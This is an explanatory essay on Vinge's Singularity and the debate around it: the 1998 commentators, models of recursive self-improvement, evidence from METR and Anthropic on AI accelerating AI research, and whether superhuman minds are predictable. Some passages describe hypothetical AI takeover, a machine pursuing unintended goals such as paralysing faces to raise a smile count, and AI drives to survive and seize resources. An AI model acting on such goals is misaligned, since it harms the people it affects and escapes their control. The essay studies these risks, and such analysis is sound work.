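Max More, a philosopher and one of the founders of the Extropian movement, thought that machines would reach human-level intelligence and that making them faster would then be easy, but he doubted that they would quickly become qualitatively smarter. He observed that people already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists have not used it to make anybody much smarter. Chislenko similarly worried that if programmers can now model the mind of a small insect, a million times more computing power will only give them "a lot of very fast insects" unless somebody finds better design methods.

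More's comparison slightly understates the advantage machines would have, because a programmer can copy a program, change one part and test the result within hours, while a cognitive scientist can't do this with a brain. His other objection is stronger, because a fast mind would still have to run experiments, wait for the results and work with slower minds.

A small change to Yudkowsky's example shows how much this matters. Let d be 1 again, but add three months to every doubling for building and testing the new chips, which no amount of thinking can shorten. The doublings now take 2.25, 1.25, 0.75 and 0.5 years, and they approach three months without going below it. Any fixed delay, however short, keeps speed from becoming infinite. But progress still becomes very fast unless the delay is long, since a quantity that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year.

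Max More thought the delays would be long. To change the world, a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, so it would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work around them. He expected progress to become faster than anything in history but still continuous, and concluded, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity." Vinge would probably have called much of this a soft takeoff, and so a kind of Singularity, if the superhuman minds arrived.

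In his replies to the commentators, Vinge referred More back to the analogy with evolution, without discussing experiments or institutions. He added that a slow transition would be much safer and that he hoped for one. Yudkowsky argued that people who expect a comfortable pace are extending a curve that human minds produced, and that the curve is no longer reliable once technology can improve the minds. He estimated that the Singularity would come between an hour and a year after the first superhuman AI. This estimate depended on very fast manufacturing. He said he had only an amateur's grasp of the subject, and he took the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler's word that such manufacturing was possible.

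### What each doubling has cost

When Hanson wrote about the number of people in chip research, he asked whether anyone had figures. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb later supplied some in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing firms' spending on chip research by the wages of skilled workers. By 2014, keeping up the two-year doubling took about 18 times as many effective researchers as in the early 1970s.

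Hanson was therefore right that the work had become harder. But an 18-fold rise over about 21 doublings means that each doubling needed only about 15 per cent more work than the last. If d is 1.15, the machines in Yudkowsky's example would reach infinity in under five years instead of four.

This calculation includes people but not their tools, which is a serious omission for chip design. If a computer twice as fast made every engineer twice as productive, the effective work per doubling would have grown by a factor of 1.15 × 2, and d would be 2.3. The true value of d probably lies between 1.15 and 2.3, depending on how much faster computers raised the engineers' productivity, and the value that separates a runaway from a slowdown lies in the same range.

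Chips are also an unusually favourable case. The estimate by Bloom and his colleagues implies that each doubling of productivity across the American economy needs more than eight times as much research as the one before. A superhuman mind that had to improve everything at once would have a much harder task than one that only had to improve computers.

### The loop in AI research

AI systems now do some of the research that produces the next AI systems, so we can ask about their own d. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes a first attempt to do so. It asks when progress would be self-sustaining, meaning that its growth rate would keep rising even if nobody added more people or chips. The answer depends on an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. Progress is self-sustaining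 if a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises the yearly amount of further improvement by more than 1 per cent.

This is the same condition as before. In Yudkowsky's example, a machine of speed x needs work proportional to x^(log₂ d) for its next doubling and does that work at speed x. The elasticity is 2 − log₂ d, which is above 1 when d is below 2. Cunningham and colleagues note that Good's explosion does not follow "unquestionably", since ideas may become harder to find or some necessary input may run short.

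They estimate the strength of the loop in three steps:

1. The efficiency of algorithms has roughly tripled each year, meaning that a given level of ability needs a third as much computing power to train. The numbers of researchers and chips have also roughly tripled each year. Each doubling of efficiency has therefore needed about twice as much research effort as the last.
2. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
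3. Each extra point makes AI more useful in research and so raises the effective amount of research effort, by an amount that nobody has measured properly.

The next doubling needs twice the effort, so those 4.5 points have to double research effort, an increase of about 15 per cent per point. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. They compare this gain with the 16-point difference between Claude Opus 4.8 and a model from February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was still doubtful. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point.

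At 9 per cent, a doubling of efficiency raises research effort by only about half, but the next doubling needs twice as much effort. So without more people or chips, each doubling would take about a third longer than the one before. On these figures, AI was speeding up AI research, but not nearly enough to make progress run away.

Cunningham and colleagues admit that the figures are weak. The fourfold gain is self-reported, they think it very likely too high, and it belongs to a different model from the one whose score they use. A twofold gain would give about 4 per cent per point. Other uncertainties could make runaway progress more likely. One estimate in their own table has algorithms improving tenfold a year, not threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. The 9 per cent is also an average since early 2025, and the effect of each point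 has probably been rising. In a note for METR (2026), two members of the team describe the calibration as "very loose" and say that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. If a company doubles its research staff and chips once, that alone eventually puts its algorithms one doubling ahead of where they would have been. The better AI that results adds a bit over half a doubling, that gain adds a bit over half of itself, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 doublings. By the same arithmetic, if a company keeps adding people and chips at a steady rate, its algorithms would eventually improve about 2.3 times as fast as they would without the loop, and then stay at that pace. This is Hanson's one-time jump, except that the jump is in the rate of progress.

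Hanson's argument about easy improvements has a modern version in Cunningham and Shetty's *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), which compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples but so far takes only the low-hanging ones. If chips run a piece of code at 50 per cent of their full speed, no agent, however clever, can make it more than twice as fast. Similarly, if training has two stages of equal cost and AI can improve only one, making that stage free would only halve the total cost. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts, and while one lasts, it looks just like the beginning of a runaway.

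They also distinguish narrow ability from broad ability. AI might become extremely good at tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as making code run faster, and this might be enough to keep the loop going. But AI would not necessarily get better at running a company or understanding a patient at the same rate.

The same paper also describes More's delays. It cites an estimate that about 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training of its models. Faster thinking does not reduce the computing power those experiments need. Delays also come from institutions. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

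### Evidence from inside the companies

Most of the direct evidence on AI speeding up AI research comes from AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from writing their own code, to getting short pieces of it from chatbots, to having agents write and edit whole files. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the company says its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since an agent may write a long program where a person would have written a short one or decided none was needed.

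Anthropic also estimates that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI R&D work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The rise is remarkable, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and Claude still works under human supervision when it "leads".

An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows that the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about 600 dollars in late August. The company presumably thinks this spending brings some benefit, but the chart does not show how much.

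Self-reports about productivity deserve particular suspicion. In a 2025 trial by Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, though the programmers believed the tools had made them faster. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model in October 2026 reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These figures come from interviews and informal polls on the office messaging system.

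METR found that the company's measured progress had only about doubled. The two results could both be true. If AI made 55 per cent of the work twelve times as fast and had no effect on the rest, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast. If the staff exaggerated, that would explain the gap equally well.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is better evidence because outsiders carried it out. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives the dates, 12 August to 29 October, and reports that METR interviewed staff and saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, with a great deal of uncertainty. If so, the pace would have risen from 1 to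 about 1.2 without AI, and AI raised it to 1.9.

METR's independence has limits. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* says that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. Team members disagreed on some points. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from the public version had more than one plausible interpretation, so outside readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than usual. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research, but thought it "hard to say exactly how much".

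Anthropic's own conclusion was more cautious than METR's. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be the automation of research. According to Mowshowitz, the company estimated in September that the speed-up was at least 1.5 times. In its filing to go public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, which implies it did not think it had yet seen a sustained doubling.

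Cotra, who did not take part in METR's assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed it. The difference between 1.9 and 2 is well within the error of the estimate. The choice of baseline may matter more. METR compared the recent pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been unusually slow, whereas the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate.

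Crossing this threshold would not show that progress was running away. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can also double the pace of progress without accelerating it further. The two cases would look much the same for the first year.

So far people still direct the research and use AI mainly as an assistant. METR found signs that AI working alone would soon matter more, and it found no evidence of a serious bottleneck, though Anthropic removed its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Good and Yudkowsky were writing about machines that do all the research themselves. Such machines would end the shortage of researchers, but they would still need chips, data and experiments. If clever thinking can largely replace experiments, the loop could become much stronger than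 it is now. Otherwise, the speed of experiments will limit progress. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to find out which is true by studying how AI companies responded to changes in the prices of labour and computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

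## Whether a world with superhuman minds is unknowable

People might be unable to foresee what superhuman minds would do, even if those minds arrived slowly. The 1998 commentators attacked this part of Vinge's idea more than any other. Vinge found that interesting, because most people he had talked to before had instead doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one.

### The goldfish analogy

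Vinge argued for unknowability mainly by comparing people with animals. Hanson's comment quotes him as saying that people would be "permanently clueless" about posthumans, as goldfish are about people. Written out in full, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Goldfish cannot understand people, because people are far more intelligent than goldfish.
2. Superhuman minds would be more intelligent than people by about as much.
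3. People therefore could not understand superhuman minds.
4. Nobody can predict what a mind will do without understanding it.
5. Superhuman minds would determine most of what happened after the Singularity.
6. Nobody could therefore predict what would happen after the Singularity.

How much the analogy implies we could understand of a superhuman world depends largely on the animal chosen. At various times Vinge also wrote of dogs, tadpoles and flatworms. In the email exchange among Finney and colleagues, he wrote that the difference between superhuman minds and ours would probably be like that between a human and a chimpanzee, adding "or a goldfish" in brackets. But chimpanzees understand people much better than goldfish do. Santino, a chimpanzee at Furuvik Zoo in Sweden, used to collect stones in the morning before the zoo opened and throw them at visitors later in the day. He seems to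 have known that visitors would come, even though he could not have said what a zoo was.

### What a goldfish lacks

Hanson thought the analogy treated intelligence as a ladder on which no creature can understand anything about those well above it. He argued that goldfish don't understand people because they seem unable to think abstractly. That would keep them from understanding snails too, so their failure to understand people would have little to do with how clever people are.

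People, on the other hand, have general language. Hanson pointed out that the best theories of language, logic and computation all distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express or compute a huge range of things, and much more restricted ones. He concluded that one mind's ability to understand another depends mostly on whether it can think abstractly at all and on how much it knows about minds. People can think abstractly, and they have whole sciences devoted to studying minds.

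He added that even very stupid computer programs can understand almost anything that somebody explains in enough detail. This is his weakest example. CYC, a project to write down common-sense knowledge in a form that computers can use, might store the fact that Anna promised Ben ten pounds and infer that she owes him money, but this would not show that the program understood promises.

Two months earlier, Hanson (1998), in *Incomprehensible Minds*, had set out what one must assume to believe in minds that people cannot understand. He argued that people can use their existing concepts to imagine many possible minds, each with its own advantages. They cannot work out how all these minds would interact, but this only means that their predictions become vague, as predictions usually do. The "incomprehensible god idea" requires the much stronger assumption that, before many of these minds existed,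 the world would start producing creatures that nobody can now imagine, and that these would be the ones that mattered.

Hanson's argument works well against the claim that people could never understand a superhuman mind, but less well against the claim that they cannot foresee one. In his comment he accepts that the best understanding of the most competitive new minds might require concepts that nobody has yet developed, but he sees no reason why somebody could not explain them to people. He takes encouragement from how much researchers had learned about quantum computers in a few years. A bright student in 1890 could probably have learned that theory too, with a teacher, but nobody then could have forecast quantum computers, because quantum mechanics did not exist yet.

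### Following every step

Damien Sullivan, who also commented in 1998, gave a more general reason for thinking that people can understand any mind. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a very simple machine with enough memory can carry out any step-by-step procedure that anything else can. A person with a pencil and enough paper can do whatever that machine does, so if a superhuman mind is a computation, a person could in principle follow it.

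Sullivan compared the difference between a human and a superhuman mind to that between an old computer and a new one with more memory and speed. He thought that any computer differs in kind from a wristwatch, but he saw no evidence of another such difference above the human level. In a passage that Hanson quotes, he complained that believers in incomprehensible machines use the Church–Turing thesis to argue that machines can think, then assume that these machines can do something beyond computation.

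Something that is possible "in principle" may still take a very long time. Suppose a machine performs 10^16 simple operations a second and a person can perform one a second by hand. The person would need about 300 million years to follow one second of the machine's thought. If all eight billion people shared the work perfectly, they would need about two weeks.

Even then, they might not understand what they had done. Searle's objection to machine thought, that manipulating symbols is not the same as understanding them, applies equally to people who do the calculations by hand. A clerk who worked through a weather forecasting program with a pencil would produce the right forecast but might never learn that the calculations were about the weather.

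Sullivan knew that speed and memory matter in practice. He granted that some ideas might have too many parts for a human memory to hold, and that beings a thousand times faster than people might "swamp us all". In *Re: The Singularity*, a post to the same email list, one participant accepted that a detailed understanding of a superintelligence might already be out of date by the time people reached it. The post compares this to an old processor trying to break codes that a much newer one changes every day. Understanding that comes this late may be enough for a historian, but it can't be used to make forecasts.

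Sullivan's thesis was that all undamaged human beings and other intelligent creatures can comprehend the same things. He did not claim to have proved it, and he added the corollary that he might never know if he was wrong.

### What insects get right

In an exchange with colleagues, Hal Finney questioned whether prediction requires understanding. He observed that insects probably don't understand anything, so it is no surprise that they don't understand people. But an insect's instincts amount to a simple model of the world, which lets a butterfly find flowers, avoid predators and rest when it needs to. Finney thought it fairer to ask whether this model also covers people in as much detail as the insect needs.

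Finney thought that simple minds can often predict something about much more complex ones. Butterflies keep away from large animals, including people, which helps them because some people do try to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have lived successfully alongside humans without knowing anything about human society. People might similarly predict some simple things about superhuman minds, even if the mental life of those minds was far beyond them.

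This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can predict a mind without understanding it, but it is not very reassuring. In the 1980s, pest controllers began putting out poisoned baits, many containing glucose. Cockroaches instinctively run from feet and eat sugar, so they ate the bait. By the early 1990s, entomologists had found cockroaches that had evolved an aversion to glucose. The species' instincts had become a better model of people, but only because a great many cockroaches with the old instincts had died.

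Insects came to survive around people through this kind of trial and error over many generations. People would have no such history when they first met superhuman minds. Unlike cockroaches, they can reason about a danger before it kills them, but they might still leave the most important thing out of their model, much as a butterfly that can avoid a net has no idea that somebody is planning to build a car park on its meadow.

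### What counts as a prediction

Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable." He concluded that people can predict something about the future whenever they have reason not to give every possibility the same probability. Before the 1996 American presidential election between Bill Clinton and Bob Dole, for example, nobody could be certain who would win, but the evidence justified giving a Clinton victory a very high probability. By this standard, total unpredictability is an extreme claim, and Nielsen called it ridiculous.

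His standard assumes that the forecaster has a good list of possibilities. There were two serious candidates in 1996, and everyone knew who they were. But suppose someone in 1800 had tried to predict how people would send urgent messages in 2000. He might have given a 50 per cent chance to faster horses, 30 per cent to signal towers and 20 per cent to pigeons. These probabilities are unequal but worthless, because the right answer is not on the list. A wiser forecaster would have given most of the probability to "something else". Vinge's claim is more plausible if it means that "something else" should get a large share of the probability, rather than that every item should get an equal share.

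Nielsen's other argument helps with this problem, because physical limits apply even to methods that nobody has thought of. Einstein's special theory of relativity implies that anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send one into the past. Sending a signal into the past is probably impossible, so superhuman minds will probably communicate no faster than light, whatever method they use.

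People may also discover new limits in theories they already have. In 1982, two groups of physicists showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Their proof used only facts about quantum mechanics that physicists had known since the 1920s. Nielsen inferred that even if anything the laws of physics allow will one day be possible, people still have plenty of work to do to find out what those laws allow.

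He gave an example from computer science called Succinct Circuit Value. A circuit is a network of simple logical switches, and a short description can specify a huge one, as "a trillion identical switches in a row" does. The problem is to find the circuit's output from such a description. In the worst cases, the time needed grows exponentially with the length of the description. If a description of *n* symbols takes 2^n steps, a machine that does 10^18 steps a second needs about 40,000 years for 100 symbols, and each further symbol doubles the time. A cleverer machine cannot avoid this by finding a better method, because no fast method exists. (Nielsen says that this also holds for quantum computers, but the proof covers only ordinary ones. For quantum computers it is a widely shared belief.)

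In his reply, Vinge recalled once suggesting that after the Singularity any goal would be attainable if a human could state it and objectively measure whether it had been achieved. He agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that would remain out of reach, though he still expected extreme successes. His suggestion was too optimistic, but it was a prediction about superhuman minds, and it was specific enough for Nielsen to correct.

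Nielsen acknowledged that the limits he had identified were arguably not the interesting ones. No one can infer from the speed of light whether superhuman minds would keep human beings alive, and he was unsure whether people could say much about future social, political and economic institutions. People forecast these badly even in today's society.

### Values and steering

Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He did not explain why, but more matter and energy would be useful for almost any large project. He also thought that if several independent agents were competing, some of their behaviour would be predictable from economics.

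Yudkowsky, commenting in the same discussion, gave a separate reason to distrust such forecasts. He argued that people fill in an unknown future with default assumptions learned from a world shaped by evolution, everyday physics and conflict between mortals. After the Singularity there might be no conflicting goals, no scarce resources, or only one agent. He concluded that anyone who wanted to argue about that world had to be able to program the argument into an AI that began with no assumptions.

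This test is demanding but fair, because it makes forecasters state their assumptions. Bostrom's point about economics does fairly well on it, because he said that the point applies only if there are several competing agents, and he suspected that there might not be. Yudkowsky did not apply the test very strictly to himself. In the same comment he announced that human civilisation would not survive, which is a forecast about the world after the Singularity.

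Bostrom thought that people might predict much more by looking at values. A superintelligence would have advanced technology and could make the world fit its values, so anyone who knew those values would know roughly where the world was going. Its creators would choose its values, so Bostrom proposed listing the ones that influential people would probably hold when somebody built the first superintelligence. Each value would have an end state, the arrangement of matter that satisfies it best, and the world would settle into one of these. He called this the track hypothesis, because history would follow a track to the end once it was on one.

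The weak point is the assumption that the machine will share its creators' values. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that a superintelligence could have unintended values only if somebody made a serious mistake. He saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose only goal was to turn the universe into park benches, but found it hard to imagine why anybody would choose to build one. However, somebody could build a machine with unintended goals by accident. A builder who wants people to be happy might measure happiness by counting smiles and give the machine the task of raising the count. The machine might do this in ways that make nobody happy, such as by paralysing people's faces. If mistakes like this are easy to make, a list of human values is a poor guide to the machine's goals. Bostrom later came to see giving a machine the right values as a central problem, and he discussed it at length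 in *Superintelligence*.

Even a correct list would leave a lot unknown. Bostrom pointed out that it might be hard to work out what arrangement of the universe would maximize pleasure, and harder still to imagine what that pleasure would feel like. He thought posthumans could in this sense be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. But people could still usefully predict much of what posthumans would do.

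Bostrom also objected that if the future were completely unpredictable, nobody would have any reason to try to make the Singularity go well. Suppose a government can either slow down a project to build a superhuman mind or let it continue. If nobody can know anything about what comes afterwards, the government has no reason to think one choice is more likely than the other to turn out well. But a little knowledge would be enough to guide it. Evidence that slowing down raises the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 51 per cent would give it a strong reason to slow down, because so much is at stake.

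So nobody who tries to influence the outcome can consistently believe the unpredictability claim in its full strength, though the claim may still be true, because people may be unable to steer it. Vinge, for example, wrote in 1993 that people had some freedom to set the initial conditions. In 1998 he went further, saying that if the takeoff was soft, speculating about superhuman minds was "a matter of life and death".

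### What Vinge conceded

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher minds in a general way. His intuition against it was based partly on analogies with distributed systems, in which networked computers divide up a task. He also saw the constantly changing processes in these systems as further support for his 1993 view that the idea of a lasting self might not survive.

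He then distinguished the strong claim, that superhuman minds would be unknowable, from the mild claim in his restatement, that progress would be less understandable than in the past. He considered the mild claim "still very credible". His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view, similar to Hanson's, increasingly plausible.

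On this view, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might not be much greater than a human intellect. People are already conscious of only a small part of what goes on in their heads. They recognise a face or think of the right word without knowing how they did it. Vinge imagined a creature much like a human but with "extraordinarily good 'intuition'", because an enormous unconscious system gathered and compared information for it. A fairly human decision-maker would choose among the system's suggestions. Vinge borrowed the idea from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who described the mind as a society of many simple agents.

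This creature would be easier to understand than a god, but not necessarily easier to predict. Suppose an ordinary chess player secretly receives advice from a powerful computer. Her opponents understand her well as a person and know she wants to win, but they can't guess her next move because they don't know what the computer has told her.

Hanson was mostly satisfied. In a post on 7 September, he wrote that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", although he "for some reason still likes to use that word". Hanson found it hard to object to "qualitatively less understandable", and he granted that more advanced technologies might allow styles of cognition radically different from human cognition.

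Hanson thought the disagreement was now about timing. Most thoughtful people would accept that if humanity's descendants survived for another billion years and kept improving their technology, their world would be very hard to imagine today. Vinge expected changes of that size within a few years of the first superhuman minds. If Hanson is right, the evidence on how fast AI can improve itself also matters for how far ahead people can see. If progress is slow, they could at least correct their forecasts as they went along.

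In a later talk, which Brand summarises in *Vernor Vinge*, Vinge still described the world after the Singularity as unknowable.

### Vingean uncertainty

A decade after the discussion, Yudkowsky explained more exactly how someone can not know what a more intelligent mind will do and still know something about the result. In two essays from 2008, "Expected Creative Surprises" and "Belief in Intelligence", he considers a game of chess against a much stronger player. If the weaker player could always predict the stronger one's next move, he could play just as well by making the same moves. So he cannot predict every move, but he can be confident that he will lose. Yudkowsky later named this combination Vingean uncertainty.

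Oddly, a person can sometimes predict the end of a process without being able to predict the steps that lead to it. Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend who drives him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight on at each junction, but he expects to end up at the airport because he believes the friend wants to get there and knows the way.

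Another of his examples shows how this differs from ordinary ignorance. Suppose the weaker player writes down, before each of the champion's turns, how likely he thinks each move is. The champion is then replaced with a device that picks moves at random according to those probabilities. The weaker player is exactly as uncertain about the device's next move as he was about the champion's, but he should now expect a much easier game, because the device's surprising moves are mostly mistakes, while the champion's were better than any he could have found.

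Chess also provides a way to measure the confidence. The Elo system gives each player a rating, which goes up and down with results. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than another's, that player's expected score is

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For a 400-point advantage this gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. For 800 points it gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. A score of 0.91 need not mean that the stronger player wins 91 per cent of the games. It could also mean 82 wins and 18 draws in a hundred.

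As the gap in skill grows, the weaker player becomes more certain of the result but no better at guessing the stronger player's moves. This is nearly the opposite of the goldfish argument, in which a more intelligent mind is always harder to predict. It also helps explain how programmers can build something that plays better than they do. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not have worked out its moves themselves, or they could have beaten Kasparov without it. But they knew it would choose moves to win, because they had designed it that way.

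### When nobody knows the goal

Chess is an unusually favourable example because everybody knows what the champion wants, the rules never change, and the rating is based on thousands of earlier games. None of this would be true of the first superhuman mind.

The missing rating is probably the smallest problem. A player can judge from a measured rating how confident to be, but anyone who saw a mind succeed at one difficult thing after another would have good reason to expect more successes even without one.

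The changing rules matter more, because a scientist can discover a new effect and use it, whereas a chess champion cannot invent a new way for the bishop to move. In an article for the website Arbital, Yudkowsky imagines a person from the tenth century trying to guess how people in the twentieth would cool their houses. The person might think of placing the windows to catch the breeze, but would not think of an air conditioner. Even after seeing the design, the person could not understand why it worked without knowing how a gas's temperature depends on its pressure.

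He could still predict that people who hate the heat and are good at solving problems would find a way to cool their houses. But he could not have predicted that one of the gases they used for cooling would damage the ozone layer. A chess game has one result, which affects nothing outside the board, but in the real world most of what an action changes may have nothing to do with its purpose. Bystanders may care more about these side effects than about whether the plan succeeded.

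Predictions suffer most when the forecaster doesn't know the stronger mind's goal. Suppose two equally good players start a game, and a much stronger player secretly chooses all the moves for one of them. A spectator wants to predict White's score. The table shows the score he should expect if he knows that the stronger player is helping White, if he is 75 per cent sure of it, and if he has no idea which side is getting help.

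| Rating advantage of the stronger player | Knows it is White | 75 per cent sure it is White | No idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

If a forecaster has no idea which side the stronger player is on, he gives each side a 50 per cent chance of winning, however large that player's advantage is. Even if he is sure that the stronger player will get the result they want, he can't tell who will win. If he is 75 per cent sure which side the stronger player is on, his forecast for that side rises with the advantage but never goes above 75 per cent. When the advantage is very large, almost all his remaining doubt is about which side the stronger player wants to win.

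This limits how useful Vingean uncertainty is to a forecaster. The prediction that a superhuman mind will probably get what it wants has almost no content until someone specifies what the mind wants. Bostrom's track hypothesis was an attempt to specify this, and it would have worked quite well if builders could reliably give machines the values they intended.

Some predictions about a superhuman mind do not require knowing its goal. A chess player who only wanted to march a pawn to the far side of the board would still have to avoid being checkmated first. Similarly, minds with very different goals might all try to survive and acquire resources, since both help with nearly any goal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued this in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), and Bostrom's sphere of colonisation is an earlier forecast of the same kind. These predictions are useful but rather general. People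 might be able to predict that a superhuman mind would want the Sun's energy, but not what it would use the energy for.

The strong form of the unpredictability claim is therefore false. People can predict that superhuman minds will be subject to physical limits and will mostly succeed at what they attempt, and that many of them will probably want resources. The narrower claim that nobody can foresee *how* such minds will do things is true almost by definition, because anyone who could foresee it would be just as capable.

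Vinge's mild claim, that the world will be less understandable after superhuman minds arrive than it was after earlier advances, also holds up, and there is a better argument for it than the goldfish argument. People in the past rarely foresaw what their descendants would invent, but they could safely assume that those descendants, being human, would want food, company and warm houses. Somebody in 1900 who predicted that the people of 2000 would still fall in love and worry about their children would have been right. Without knowing how a superhuman mind came to have its goals, nobody can safely assume that it would want the same things.

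## Whether the claim can be tested

Vinge's mild claim is about a world with superhuman minds, so nobody can fully test it until such minds exist. The computer scientist Nick Szabo went further in 2011, writing on his blog, *Unenumerated*, that claims about general machine intelligence were too vague to falsify and therefore fell outside science.

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. The philosopher Karl Popper made falsifiability the criterion for a scientific claim in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). "All swans are white" is falsifiable because one black swan would refute it. No amount of searching can refute "There is a purple swan somewhere," because the swan may be on the next lake, but the claim could still be true, and finding one purple swan would prove it.

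### What waiting can refute

The claim that somebody will one day create superhuman minds can't be proven false, because if nobody has done it after a thousand years, somebody may still do it the year after. Vinge's 1993 forecast is easier to test because it gives dates. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. It did not come before 2005, and at the end of 2026 four years of the range remain.

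In his notes for a talk at a conference on applied AI, Vinge (2010) wrote that his friends had begun to ask whether the Singularity was on schedule, and he answered that he still expected it within the dates he had given in 1993. His forecast had 37 years to come true when he made it and 20 when he repeated it, so it was becoming riskier.

"Surprised" is weaker than "wrong". Suppose Vinge's wording amounts to a 90 per cent chance that the Singularity happens by the end of 2030, and a sceptic puts the chance at 10 per cent. If it doesn't happen by then, Vinge isn't strictly refuted, because he allowed a 10 per cent chance of that. But the sceptic gave that outcome a 90 per cent chance, nine times the chance Vinge gave it, so anyone who began by trusting the two equally should now trust the sceptic nine times as much.

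Vinge's 1998 restatement is much harder to refute, because he said only that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued. If it hasn't appeared by 2031, a defender can reply that progress did not continue in the right way, or that plausible things often fail to happen. The dates don't belong in the definition, but very little of the claim can be tested without them.

The other parts of the idea vary in how easily they can be tested. At different times Vinge allowed the transition to take anything from a few hours to about a century, and almost any history that includes superhuman minds would fit that range. His opinion that a very hard takeoff was the most likely outcome is much easier to test. It would be false if human governments still ran the world after superhuman minds had been at work for ten years. The prediction that people will have to discard their models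 is testable only if somebody writes the models down first. For example, economists have long observed that wages make up more than half of national income in rich countries. If that were still true long after superhuman minds arrived, at least one important model would have survived.

Vinge did not count an unrecognisable Singularity as a Singularity. In one respect this helps his critics, because a believer cannot defend the forecast in 2031 by claiming that the Singularity happened unnoticed.

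People would still have to agree on what counts as superhuman, and a bet on a simpler question shows how detailed such an agreement may need to be. In 2002 Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet 20,000 dollars on whether, by 2029, a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Under their rules, three judges each interview the computer and three people, spending two hours with each. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must rank it at least as human as two of the three people. The result depends on details like these. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people who had chatted for five minutes with both a person and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73 per cent of the time, but this doesn't show what they would have decided after two hours.

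### The horizon that moves away

If Michael Lorrey's objection is right, the Singularity could not be tested at any date. In a post that Finney and colleagues reprint, he drew a chart of advancement against time, with the observer always at the centre. As people advance, he argued, they get closer to what lies ahead, but they can also see further. They still think of themselves as ordinary humans and use "superhuman" for whatever they might become next. He therefore thought that nobody would ever reach the Singularity.

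Alexander Chislenko made a similar point in Hanson's discussion. He preferred the phrase "Concept Horizon", because a horizon belongs to an observer, has many possible points of entry and never stays in one place. He asked how long one has to wait before calling a system unpredictable. He also thought that for most people the Singularity had already arrived, since they had never understood the forces changing their world.

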